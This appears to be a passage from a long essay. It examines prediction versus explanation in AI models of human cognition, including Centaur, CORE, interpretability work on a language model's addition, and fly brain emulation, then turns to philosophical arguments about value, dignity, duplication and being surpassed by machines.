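| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The first row covers the tenth of participants whose data Binz and colleagues left out of training. They compared Centaur with 14 other models, most of them developed by psychologists for particular kinds of task, and Centaur outperformed them in all but one experiment.

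The new story in the second row used magic carpets in place of spaceships. In the version Centaur had trained on, a participant chooses between two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. On the planet, the participant chooses between two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Psychologists use this "two-step task" to separate planning from habit. Suppose a spaceship goes to the wrong planet and the participant finds treasure there. Someone acting from habit will take the same spaceship again. Someone who plans will switch to the other one, which usually flies to that planet. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, its games included habit, planning and mixtures of the two, as people's games do.

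The third row makes Centaur look slightly better than it is, because the psychologists' model used settings from a game with two options. With three options, that model did little better than random guessing, which would score 1.10. But Centaur hadn't been trained on a game with exactly three options either, and it still did reasonably well.

In one test, Centaur predicted moves in simple games correctly 64 per cent of the time when the player was human, but only 35 per cent when the player was artificial with matched statistics. People show the same difference. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this means Centaur "has picked up on some kind of things that are important for human cognition". *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues instead that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because the same training would probably work on any data with regularities, whether or not people had produced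 it. Both could be right, because Centaur has learned regularities specific to people but might have learned the artificial player's habits just as well from different training data.

### From a prediction to a rule

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve an explanation, which is a better reason to value Centaur than its scores. In the experiment they chose, people picked one of two products after seeing which of four experts, who differed in reliability, had recommended each. The researchers gave the data to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and asked it to explain the choices. One explanation it gave was that people count the recommendations and use the most reliable expert only to break a tie.

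This rule fitted better than the three that the original researchers had considered, but much worse than Centaur (181.7 versus 72.5, where lower is better). Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In all of these, people had picked the product with fewer recommendations because a more reliable expert had recommended it.

Suppose only the best expert recommends a kettle, and the two worst recommend a toaster. Under the original rule, people choose the toaster because it has more recommendations, without considering the experts' reliability. Binz and colleagues replaced this with a rule in which people always consider both the number of recommendations and the experts' reliability, so someone who cares enough about reliability will choose the kettle. The new rule scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and is easy to understand.

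The new rule is the explanation. The researchers used Centaur only to find what to investigate, so they didn't have to understand how it made its predictions. The experiment had fewer than a hundred participants, too few to train a predictive model from scratch. One example doesn't show how often this will work, but it's a sensible way to get from prediction to explanation.

### What if the instructions are missing or wrong?

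Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was using accidental patterns in the data instead of following the tasks. They altered its prompts for the four tasks on which it had done best. In one version they deleted the instructions. In another they deleted everything except the participant's previous choices. In the third they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever the rest of the text said. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the order as "Please choose option A", which is not what the paper used.)

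Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when given no instructions or the false ones, and on two when given only a list of earlier choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate answers.

The instruction to press J every time is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant would do next, and the rest of the prompt still showed a participant who often pressed other keys. A psychologist who read that someone was told to press J every time but pressed I on half the trials wouldn't predict J either. The prompt that listed only choices is more worrying because it contained no task at all. But Centaur did significantly worse with all three altered prompts than with the originals, so it was using some of the information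 that had been removed.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* tested this on a larger scale, with smaller models that had the same kind of training as Centaur. It measures how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives when something is missing from the prompt:

R = (ln *k* − altered score) / (ln *k* − original score)

Here *k* is the number of options, and ln *k* is the score for random guessing. With two options, guessing scores 0.693. If a model scores 0.443 with the full prompt and 0.483 without instructions, R is 0.21/0.25, or 0.84.

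Across 27 experiments, 0.84 was in fact the average without instructions. When the researchers also replaced what participants had seen and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", R fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the choices left, it was −0.26. So these models depend heavily on the content of the experiment, and a person's earlier choices are usually not enough. (A prompt full of "some points" is also unlike anything in the training data, and part of the collapse may come from that.)

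Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks and had not refuted the general approach, but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof". The Centaur researchers had not answered Live Science's questions by publication.

Other tests measured more than choices. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. Such differences can distinguish two systems that give the same answers, and here they are evidence against the idea that Centaur works as people do.

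### Can other models do what Centaur did?

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* tests whether Centaur's results are special by giving the two-step task to five general-purpose language models with no training on psychology experiments. These models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the psychologists' model.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because the general models could consult a file that listed, for each trial, which aliens would hand over treasure. When the researchers removed that information for the current trial, the scores of the two models they retested rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 of a coin toss. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an ordinary language model can match Centaur using only the information participants had.

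The paper's comparison with brain scans has a similar problem. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, and it predicted them better than Llama's did. They took this as a sign that training on human choices had made the model's internal activity more like that of a human brain. The LAPITHS researchers asked language models to write down how active 14 brain regions would be at each decision. The best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real scans, while Centaur's predictions peaked at about 0.37.

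The two numbers measure different things, as the paper acknowledges, and the prompt included a sample of typical activity in the 14 regions. Someone who has seen Madrid's average temperature for each month can predict next year's averages fairly closely without knowing any meteorology. The result is still a good warning about correlations, because if some regions are always more active than others during a task, a model can match the overall pattern without capturing anything about a particular decision.

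The paper also lists four features that human learning in this task is supposed to have: gradual learning from feedback, planning with a model of where the spaceships go, memory that lasts from the choice to the outcome, and a limit on how much that memory holds. It credits Centaur only with lasting memory. It rules out gradual learning because Centaur's adjustable numbers stay fixed during the task, and planning because nobody built in a planning step. Neither reason is conclusive, because a network with fixed numbers can still keep a running estimate in its changing activity, and training might have produced a planning step that nobody designed. Researchers would have to examine Centaur's internal activity to find out whether it does either.

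### A smaller model with known parts

*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, October 2026) describes large predictive models such as Centaur as black boxes. Binz and Schulz, who had also worked on Centaur, instead built a model called CORE from a few principles that psychologists already accepted. It has 452,608 adjustable numbers, about 150,000 times fewer than Centaur.

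CORE consists of six layers of memory. Each stores associations, lets them fade, and records only the part of an experience that it failed to predict. For a single association, the rule is

*m′* = *αm* + *β*(*x* − *αm*)

where *m* is the stored value, *x* is what actually happens, *α* is the share that survives forgetting, and *β* is the learning rate. Suppose *α* is 0.9, *β* is 0.5, the memory starts empty, and *x* is 1 each time. After one experience the memory holds 0.5. That fades to 0.45 before the next experience, which leaves an error of 0.55, and half of the error brings the memory up to 0.725. This is a close relative of the rule that describes dopamine neurons. CORE also adjusts *α* and *β* to the context.

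Binz and Schulz trained CORE on seven million choices from 137 experiments and tested it on about 600,000 choices from other participants. Its average score works out at 0.44, compared with 0.65 for Centaur (lower is better). The comparison may be unfair, because Centaur had learned from an earlier collection of experiments and Binz and Schulz don't mention retraining it. A standard network of similar design, trained on the same data as CORE, scored 0.55.

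CORE also took part in experiments by itself, to test whether it reproduced effects that the original researchers had found in people. It reproduced 50 out of 67. These included all 11 effects to do with exploring unfamiliar options, but only 7 out of 12 in language and social judgement, where people rely on knowledge from outside the laboratory. It also missed some signs of planning, which is unsurprising because it has no mechanism for planning.

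CORE's parts are known, so Binz and Schulz could remove them one at a time. The model reproduced 42 effects when they removed forgetting, but only 22 when they cut its six layers to one. The first result suggests that forgetting helps people respond to the present situation. The second is harder to interpret, because removing five layers also removes most of the adjustable numbers, which would make almost any network perform worse.

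Binz and Schulz write that CORE's "principles are interpretable, but its computations are not". They know that it stores errors and forgets, but it learned what to attend to, and when, in training. They still understand it better than anyone understands Centaur, and each failure suggests something to add.

### A microprocessor as a test of neuroscience

Would looking inside be enough? In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording published *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, in which they applied common methods of brain research to a chip that engineers understood completely. The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in a slightly altered form, an Atari games console. It has about 3,500 transistors. Enthusiasts had photographed one and worked out its circuit, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record every transistor at every moment,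 which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. For behaviour, they had it start up three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall!*

They first removed each transistor in turn, as a neurologist might study the effects of an injury. About 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many made no difference to any. Removing others stopped one game but left another running. These transistors perform small general operations, such as part of an addition, which one game needed and another didn't. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that they are *Donkey Kong* transistors, but the program that makes a game *Donkey Kong* isn't in the chip's wiring.

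Another common method is to look for cells that respond to some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although their function has very little to do with brightness. When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, they saw rhythms that resembled brain waves. A statistical method that looks for shared patterns picked out the chip's clock signal, which is real and important, but didn't show what the chip was computing. They already had all the data, so collecting more wouldn't have helped.

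A neuroscientist can fairly object that the chip uses the same few circuits for every program, while parts of the brain specialise, so a brain injury often does reveal something about what the damaged part was for. Three games are also a very small set of tasks. An investigator who could write her own programs, such as one that only adds, would soon notice which transistors mattered for adding. Jonas and Kording's results show only that these methods can produce convincing findings about the wrong things, not that the chip is beyond understanding. In Marr's terms, the two researchers were collecting facts about the hardware without a good idea of the task or the procedure.

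### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Researchers have since had more success with a system that nobody understood beforehand. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, examines the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had learned to add during training, without being programmed to, and its developers didn't know how it added.

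The activity inside such a model is a long list of numbers that mean little individually. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal calculations using units that are easier to interpret, called features. One feature might be active for numbers that end in 6. The researchers traced which features had contributed to a particular answer, then suppressed some of them in the original model to check that the answer changed as expected.

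When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other worked out only the last digit, by combining a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. If the estimate is from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. That method is correct, but the model had used a different one. It had presumably learned to describe addition from text in which people explain sums, and separately learned to add because training rewarded correct answers.

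People make a similar mistake. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described laying out four identical pairs of stockings and asking shoppers to choose the best. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. When asked why, the shoppers cited the stockings' quality, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. So asking people or models how they did something can't replace investigating how they did it.

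The addition study comes much closer to an explanation than anything yet known about Centaur. It gives a functional explanation, which the researchers tested by suppressing features. But they reported that their tracing gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the second network captured only part of what the model was doing.

A model's method of addition gives psychologists something to look for in people that nobody had to think of first, though it doesn't show how people add. Serre and Pavlick give another example. Inside some language models, adding one list of numbers to the activity for "good" produces "bad", and adding another produces the Spanish "bueno". The same additions work for other words. If human brains organise meanings in this way, brain recordings should show similarly regular shifts between a word and its opposite, which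 neuroscientists can check.

### A fruit fly's brain

Another way to study a brain is to copy its wiring and see what the copy does. In 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published a map of the about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections in an adult fruit fly's brain. Researchers cut the brain into thousands of very thin slices, photographed them with an electron microscope, and traced each neuron from slice to slice with the help of AI and a lot of human checking.

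Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier version of the map into a working model, which they described that year in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Every model neuron follows the same rule. Incoming signals raise or lower its voltage, which otherwise drifts back to a resting level, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. The number of connections between any two neurons comes from the map. Another program had estimated from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and that estimate determined whether the neuron's signals raise or lower the voltage of the neurons receiving them.

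Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage reaches 7 millivolts above rest, and each active connection changes that voltage by a quarter of a millivolt. The neuron needs 28 excitatory connections active together to fire, or 36 if eight inhibitory connections are also active.

When Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the brain and reached a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, the tube it feeds through. By silencing neurons in the model one at a time, they could see which ones this response depended on. They tested the model's predictions in living flies, using light to switch particular neurons on or off, and roughly nine in ten of the predictions they could check were right. The model also predicted that bitter tastes would suppress the response to sugar, and it identified a circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae when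 they are touched.

This was surprising because the model leaves out hormones and learning. Its neurons are also silent until someone stimulates them, and they differ only in their connections. Wiring evidently accounts for much of feeding and grooming. The model also offers some explanation, because researchers can follow and interrupt its path from taste to movement. Jonas and Kording's wiring diagram was just as complete, but Shiu and colleagues started with a well-defined behaviour and knew which neurons were at each end of the path. The model would probably do badly at behaviour that depends on hunger, mood or memory.

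Serre and Pavlick discuss a model of the mouse's visual cortex that researchers built from recordings of neural activity. For the fly, researchers had started from a wiring diagram and had to guess the activity. The mouse model predicts how neurons will respond to new kinds of images, and it even contains information about their types and connections. But it doesn't show how the circuit produces those responses, because it was fitted to the recorded activity and may produce it differently.

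### How far away is a human brain?

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. The images took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger, so images of it at the same resolution would take up well over a billion terabytes. Nobody has mapped even a whole mouse brain in this way.

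Size may not be the main difficulty. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, but they still can't reproduce its full range of behaviour from the diagram. A map of connections doesn't show how strong each connection is, how it changes with experience, or how chemicals drifting between neurons affect their activity. Researchers can measure some of these things in a few living cells at a time, but not throughout a brain. The electron microscopes used to map the connections require dead tissue cut into thin slices.

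In 2025 the MICrONS collaboration published the nearest thing so far to a combined measurement of brain activity and wiring in a mammal. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse as it watched videos, then mapped the wiring of the same cubic millimetre of brain. With both sets of data, they can check guesses about what the connections do. No comparable method exists for a whole human brain, and the mouse recording required genetically altered neurons and a window in the skull.

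These gaps matter more for copying a particular person than for learning how brains work in general. Shiu and colleagues could take the wiring of one fly and test their predictions on others, because flies find sugar in much the same way. An emulation of someone's grandmother would need her memories, which probably depend on the strengths of her own connections. In the strict sense, which requires the same internal processes, nobody is close to emulating a human brain in 2026, and even the fly model is only a partial copy. (Whether an emulation would feel anything is a separate question.)

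If the measurements did become possible, a copy might behave exactly as the grandmother would have. Serre and Pavlick discuss "digital twins", models whose output nobody could tell apart from a particular brain's, and point out that building one would still be only a success at prediction. Researchers might have replaced one system they don't understand with another that is just as complicated, though easier to experiment on.

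## Does a mind lose worth if it can be copied or surpassed?

A perfect digital twin of someone's grandmother could trouble her family even if they learned nothing from it about how her mind works. If a technician can make another mind just like hers, or a machine can outdo her at everything she does, she may seem to be worth less than they had thought. People have the same worry about humanity as a whole, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter fears machines will eclipse. Whether the worry is justified depends on what kind of worth we mean.

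### Value and significance

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2013) discusses an older fear, that people don't matter because the universe is so big. He notes that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own properties, so its surroundings can't change it. If pain is bad because of what it feels like, a toothache is just as bad in an infinite universe as in a tiny one.

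Significance is how much attention or concern a thing merits, given what else of value is in view. A stain on a suit may be worth fussing over on an ordinary morning, but the same stain isn't worth fussing over for someone who has just witnessed a terrible accident. Kahane makes the same point about *Hamlet* in *Anybody Out There?*. If several other Elizabethan playwrights had been as good as Shakespeare, the loss of an early copy would matter less, though the play would be just as wonderful.

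### Why it would matter if humanity were alone

Kahane thinks the size of the universe is irrelevant to our significance, because nearly all of it is empty. A patient in a ward full of people in agony has to compete for the nurse's attention. A patient alone in an enormous hall has no competition, however far away the walls are. What matters is therefore whether anyone else is out there. Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

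1. How important a thing is in some domain depends on how much difference it makes to the total intrinsic value there, compared with other things.
2. If only one thing in the universe has intrinsic value, the universe's total value is simply the value of that thing, which therefore makes the greatest possible difference.
3. Life on Earth has intrinsic value.
4. Therefore, if nothing beyond the Earth has intrinsic value, life on Earth is as important on the scale of the universe as anything can be.

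To reach a conclusion about humans, Kahane adds the common assumption that human lives and achievements are far more valuable than those of other animals. Other animals would still share in the importance. The philosopher David Benatar objected that even toads would then be cosmically impressive. Kahane readily agrees, because a toad would be astonishing if the rest of the universe were lifeless.

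Kahane finds it absurd that lifeless things could together have more value than everything on Earth. Someone might object that if the Grand Canyon is valuable in itself, then presumably so are trillions of canyons on other planets, and their combined value might be greater than Earth's. Kahane replies that a god choosing between creating a universe of magnificent canyons that nobody would ever see and a duller one with sentient life should plainly choose the one with life.

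Benatar and the philosopher Nick Hughes have a different objection, that nothing can be important on a cosmic scale unless it has effects on that scale, and humans have almost none beyond their own planet. Kahane asks them to imagine a device that changes the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. Its owners would have vast causal power, but using it would make nothing better or worse, and it is hard to see why that power would make them important. Causal reach usually matters because it lets people affect more things of value. The mayor of New York City is more important than the governor of Alaska, even though the governor is responsible for far more land. Humans could make a large difference to the universe's total value just by being the part of it that has value.

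Nobody knows whether humans are alone in the universe, so Kahane claims only that they may be significant in this way. He adds that this would be nothing to boast about, because it would only mean that they are better than cosmic dust.

Kahane thinks that being alone would raise our value as well as our significance. A damaged antique statue is more precious if few others like it survive, and intelligent life might likewise be more precious if it is rare. This extra value is extrinsic, meaning it depends on what else exists, so discovering other minds would reduce it. But rarity seems to matter more for kinds of things than for individuals. If an epidemic killed all but ten people, those ten would have a new importance as the last of humanity, but a toothache would hurt them no more than before.

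### A numerical example

Suppose we could measure intrinsic value in units, and the only known things of value were the lives of a certain population, with a total value of 100. Explorers then discover other minds whose lives have a value of 9,900, which brings the known total to 10,000.

| | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the population | 100 | 100 |
| Total value in view | 100 | 10,000 |
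| Population's share of the total | 100% | 1% |
| Total if the population died out | 0 | 9,900 |
| Value lost if it died out | 100 | 100 |

The population's share has fallen to a hundredth of what it was, but its members' friendships are as good as before and their illnesses are as bad. If they all died, the loss would still be 100.

Our extinction would be just as great a loss if the universe were full of intelligent life, though this is easy to overlook. Kahane writes that it would then be "no more than a sad footnote", which may be right about how much space it would deserve in a history of the universe. But suppose a doctor could save all of humanity with a medicine that nobody else needs. Discovering other intelligent life would not weaken her reason to do so. It would affect what she should do only if the other beings needed the medicine too, or if she were too busy with them to notice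 that humans were ill.

The discovery does remove one special reason for concern, because intelligent life would now continue after the population's death. Before the discovery, their death would have been the end of everything valuable, which some people think would be worse than just a loss of 100 units.

Population growth has already had a similar effect on individuals. There were about a billion people in 1800 and more than eight billion now, so one person's share of humanity is about an eighth of what it was. Kahane accepts that individuals are insignificant for this reason and, adapting Sartre, writes that "insignificance is other people". Yet hardly anyone would conclude that a broken leg matters less today than it did in 1800.

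### From aliens to machines

Kahane's argument is about life elsewhere in the universe. Applying it to artificial minds is an inference, but seems reasonable because the argument depends on how much value other minds have, not on where they came from.

A machine would reduce humanity's share of the total value only if it had intrinsic value. If intrinsic value requires experience, a machine that feels nothing adds nothing to the total, even if it is much better than us at mathematics. It could still be important because of its effects. Kahane notes that the death of Archduke Franz Ferdinand was historically important almost entirely because of what it led to. Similarly, a machine without feelings that cured malaria would be extremely important, but we would have no reason to sympathize with it as we do with the patients.

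If machines have experiences, the number of beings with experiences could grow very quickly, because copying a program is much easier than raising a child. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) raises the possibility that the interests of AI systems might outweigh those of humans, either because there are so many systems or because a single one matters so much. This would be a far more serious problem than hurt pride, because people in the example would have to decide whether to spend their resources on the 100 or the 9,900.

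Machines also differ from aliens because humans would have made them. On Kahane's account, one way to measure a thing's importance is to ask how much value there would have been without it. If humans had never existed, neither their own 100 units nor the machines' 9,900 would have existed. By this measure, creating such machines would make humanity more important in the history of the universe. But once the machines could look after themselves, they would keep their 9,900 units even if humanity later died out, and people competing with them for electricity might take little comfort in having created them.

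### Is there a cosmic point of view?

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that worries about cosmic significance were confused. In a passage that Kahane quotes, he distinguishes between failing a test of cosmic significance and recognising that "there is no such test". In his view, our activities can have or lack significance only from our own point of view.

Kahane replies that Williams confuses the question of where value comes from with the question of how much of the world we consider when we compare the value of things. Even if all value comes from human attitudes, we can judge that it was bad for a prehistoric mammal to die in agony millions of years before humans existed, just as someone who thinks that mathematics is a human invention can still calculate the age of the universe. Kahane uses "the cosmic standpoint" to mean only an impartial comparison that leaves nothing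 out, so nobody has to imagine the cosmos doing the comparing.

This seems a good answer, and there is another reason Williams's objection may not help much against artificial minds. If machines had experiences and could judge how things were going for them, they would have their own points of view, so nobody would need to appeal to the universe's point of view.

At the end of "The Human Prejudice", Williams imagines that wise and well-meaning aliens arrive and want to run human affairs, and that some humans agree that the aliens know best. He suggests that the remaining question for those humans is "Which side are you on?" This is an argument from loyalty, and Kahane allows for something like it, since he accepts that things can deserve special attention from our personal standpoint. A woman may sit with her dying mother without first checking whether a stranger is dying more painfully.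 But her loyalty doesn't make the stranger's pain less bad, and loyalty to humanity wouldn't make a machine's pain less bad.

### Price and dignity

Significance is comparative, so a rival can always make something less significant. Many people believe that human beings also have a worth, usually called dignity, that can't be compared or traded.

Immanuel Kant gave the classic account of the difference between price and dignity in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Kant wrote that skill and hard work have a market price, that wit and imagination have a price that depends on taste, and that keeping a promise on principle has a different kind of worth. On this view, if a machine translates novels better and more cheaply than a human translator, it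 lowers the price of her skill and may ruin her living, but it doesn't reduce her dignity.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, describes this sort of worth as a status. Saying that a person has it means that she is worth caring about for her own sake, not that she contains a large amount of something good. The example with 100 and 10,000 units therefore can't represent dignity, because assigning people a number of units already gives them something like a price.

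Kant held that people have this status because they can act on moral principles they recognise for themselves, and he attributed dignity to rational beings in general, not just to humans. If a machine really had this capacity, and didn't merely imitate it, it would have dignity whatever it was made of. Greater intelligence would not give it more dignity than we have, just as a brilliant person has no more than an average one. The difficulty with Kant's view is that newborn babies don't yet have the capacity, and people with advanced dementia may have lost it. Some Kantians reply that dignity depends on the kind of being someone is, or on what they could become or once were, but then dignity no longer comes from having the capacity itself.

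Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica Humanitas", published in May 2026, avoids this difficulty by teaching, in paragraphs 50 to 53, that a person's worth doesn't depend on abilities or achievements. The Pope presents humanity as a gift from God and, LaPresse (2026) reports, holds that no machine will ever be able to replace its splendour. On this view, a person who lost every ability would keep their full dignity, and a machine wouldn't gain any by acquiring all human abilities.

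This view protects the weakest people better than Kant's does, but someone who doesn't believe in God will need another reason to accept it. It also leaves unclear whether a machine could ever have dignity, because Catholics traditionally believe that God creates each human soul directly, and no test of a machine's abilities could show whether God had given it a soul.

Other philosophers base moral status on the capacity to feel. This covers babies, most people with dementia and many animals, as well as any machine that can suffer. The three views give different results:

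| Basis of the status | Person with advanced dementia | Machine that acts on moral principles but feels nothing | Machine that can suffer but has no moral principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral capacity | Doubtful | Has it | Lacks it |
| Gift of God | Has it | Its abilities don't settle the matter | Its feelings don't settle the matter |
| Capacity to feel | Has it | Lacks it | Has it |

(Some philosophers would say that nothing can act on moral principles without feeling anything, in which case the middle machine is impossible.)

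### Does sharing a status make it worth less?

None of these views implies that people would lose dignity if machines gained it. The word "dignity" used to mean high rank, which loses value when more people share it. If a king made everybody a duke, the title would mean very little. But a person's claim not to be tortured is just as strong even though eight billion other people have the same claim.

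Sharing a status can still reduce the power of those who already have it. When a country gives women the vote, the men remain full citizens, but each man's vote has about half the influence it had before. If a company could make a million new citizens overnight by copying a program, the existing citizens might lose control of their government without losing any dignity. That would be a reason to think carefully about who gets a vote and who may make copies, but not a reason to deny that the copies matter.

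Religious believers provide some evidence that people can accept being surpassed. Kahane points out that if a perfect God exists, humans are of negligible value in comparison, so they have a better chance of being central in a universe without God. Believers have nevertheless lived for thousands of years with the idea of a being who is better than they are in every respect. Many of them don't feel that this lowers their dignity, and in the encyclical it is God who gives people their dignity in the first place. (It may help that God doesn't compete with them for jobs.)

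### Could a duplicate replace the original?

Kant thought that a person has no equivalent, but an exact duplicate seems to be a perfect equivalent. Suppose technicians scan a woman while she sleeps and make a duplicate with the same memories and character. Assume the duplicate has experiences, though whether it would is a separate question.

If the original and the copy both wake up, there are two people. Killing the original would then leave only one, and the survivor's being just like her would not excuse it. Nobody thinks murder is less serious when the victim has an identical twin.

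It is harder to say what is wrong if the scan destroys the original, for example because the technicians have to slice her brain. One person exists before the scan and one after it, with the same qualities. If only the amount of value in the world mattered, nothing would have gone wrong.

The Oxford political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argued in *Rescuing conservatism* that something can go wrong in such a case. He defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. People can value a thing because of their own relationship to it, as the woman's family values her. Cohen thought they can also value it as the particular thing it is, not just for the value it carries. In a passage quoted by Nebel, he says that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to produce a slightly better one treats the first statue as a mere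 "vessel of aesthetic value".

*Destroying one ecosystem and constructing another*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, gives the example of a government that lets developers flatten Blenheim Palace for a shopping mall as long as they build a replica nearby. Most people would be disturbed, even if the replica were just as beautiful. Similarly, if a husband is perfectly content with a duplicate of his wife because it is as kind and funny as she was, it seems that he loved kindness and humour and that she just happened to have them.

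*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) offers a simpler explanation of many such cases: a thing's history can be part of its value. The replica wasn't built for the first Duke of Marlborough, so it is worth less than the palace. The duplicate remembers a wedding it didn't attend. Someone who wants only to maximise value can therefore object to both replacements without accepting Cohen's bias. But history can't fully explain why we object to replacing people. A newborn has hardly any history, yet its parents would be horrified if a hospital destroyed it and gave them a duplicate.

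### The objection to Cohen

Cohen's bias has a limit, because he allowed replacement when the gain is large enough. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, expresses this as a condition. We should replace *x* with *y* only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

Here *x* and *y* are the intrinsic values of the two things, and Δ(*x*) is the extra value that *x* has as an existing particular thing. Suppose a statue has an intrinsic value of 10 and an extra value of 3. A new statue with an intrinsic value of 12 would be an improvement of only 2, which is less than 3, so we should keep the old one. We should also keep it if the alternative is an exact duplicate, which would be no improvement.

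Bader objects that the new statue, once made, will also be an existing particular thing, with an extra value of its own, say 3 again, for a total of 15. We ought then to oppose the replacement beforehand, when we expect to lose 13 and gain 12, but be pleased afterwards, when we find that we lost 13 and gained 15. We can avoid this inconsistency by counting the new statue's extra value from the start, but then the bias towards the old one disappears. We would have no reason to mind an exact duplicate, because we would lose 13 and gain 13.

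This is a strong objection to the idea that things are irreplaceable because they have additional value. Nebel adds that a thing can be valuable for its own sake and still be replaceable. Suppose a collector loses one of Princess Diana's dresses while acquiring another that is just as valuable in the same way. It isn't obvious that she has much to regret. And no one has a reason to keep a pleasant sensation when a slightly more pleasant one is available.

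Bader suggests that it is more promising to say that existing things have a status we should respect than that they have extra value. Nebel develops a similar idea. On this view, our reason for keeping something worth caring about for its own sake is that the thing itself is better off if it survives. The destructive scan is bad for the woman, who loses the rest of her life. Many philosophers hold that coming into existence can't be better for a person than never existing, so making the duplicate doesn't compensate for her loss. The scan therefore harms one person without making anyone else better off, and Bader's sums aren't needed.

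Nebel's explanation fits people better than it fits statues, since it is a little odd to say that smashing a statue makes it worse off. Philosophers disagree about whether existence can benefit a person. But even if the duplicate benefits from existing, that doesn't automatically justify killing someone else.

The best reply is that the scan may not harm the woman at all. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a machine that records every cell in his body, destroys the body, and makes a replica on Mars. He argued that what matters in survival is the continuity of a person's memories, character and intentions, so having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival. If Parfit was right, everything that matters about the woman's survival would continue after the scan. That wouldn't make her replaceable in the sense that worried Cohen, because it wouldn't justify swapping her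 for a kinder and funnier stranger.

The disagreement would matter in practice to anyone who kept a copy of their mind as a backup. Suppose a man dies in a car crash and technicians start up a copy they made the day before. On Parfit's view, he has lost roughly a day. On the view that a person can't survive as a copy, he is dead, and the copy is someone else who has his memories.

Parfit also imagined a newer machine that leaves the original person alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within days while his replica lives on. By Parfit's reasoning, this should hardly trouble him, but most people in his position would still want treatment.

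## Do human accomplishments still count when machines can match them?

People could keep their full dignity and still find that machines had made their accomplishments look small. Hofstadter has feared this for decades, although he always believed that brains are matter obeying physical laws and that a computer could in principle do whatever they do. He thought minds were far too intricate for computers to match them soon. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. He also thought a program able to compose like Chopin would first have to live in the world and have feelings about it.

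### The wrong mazurka

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Hofstadter had been wrong about chess, but this didn't upset him much. He wrote that Deep Blue had shown chess to be "more mechanical than we had realized", as earlier computers had done for arithmetic.

Music upset Hofstadter far more. The composer David Cope had written a program called EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence), which cut a composer's scores into short fragments and joined them in new orders. It kept patterns that recurred across the composer's works, so the result had a recognisable style. Hofstadter played one of its Chopin-style mazurkas on his piano and found it coherent and troubling. Then, during a lecture at the Eastman School of Music, a pianist played a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI, and Hofstadter asked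 the audience which was which. Many of the school's music theorists and composers took EMI's piece for the real Chopin.

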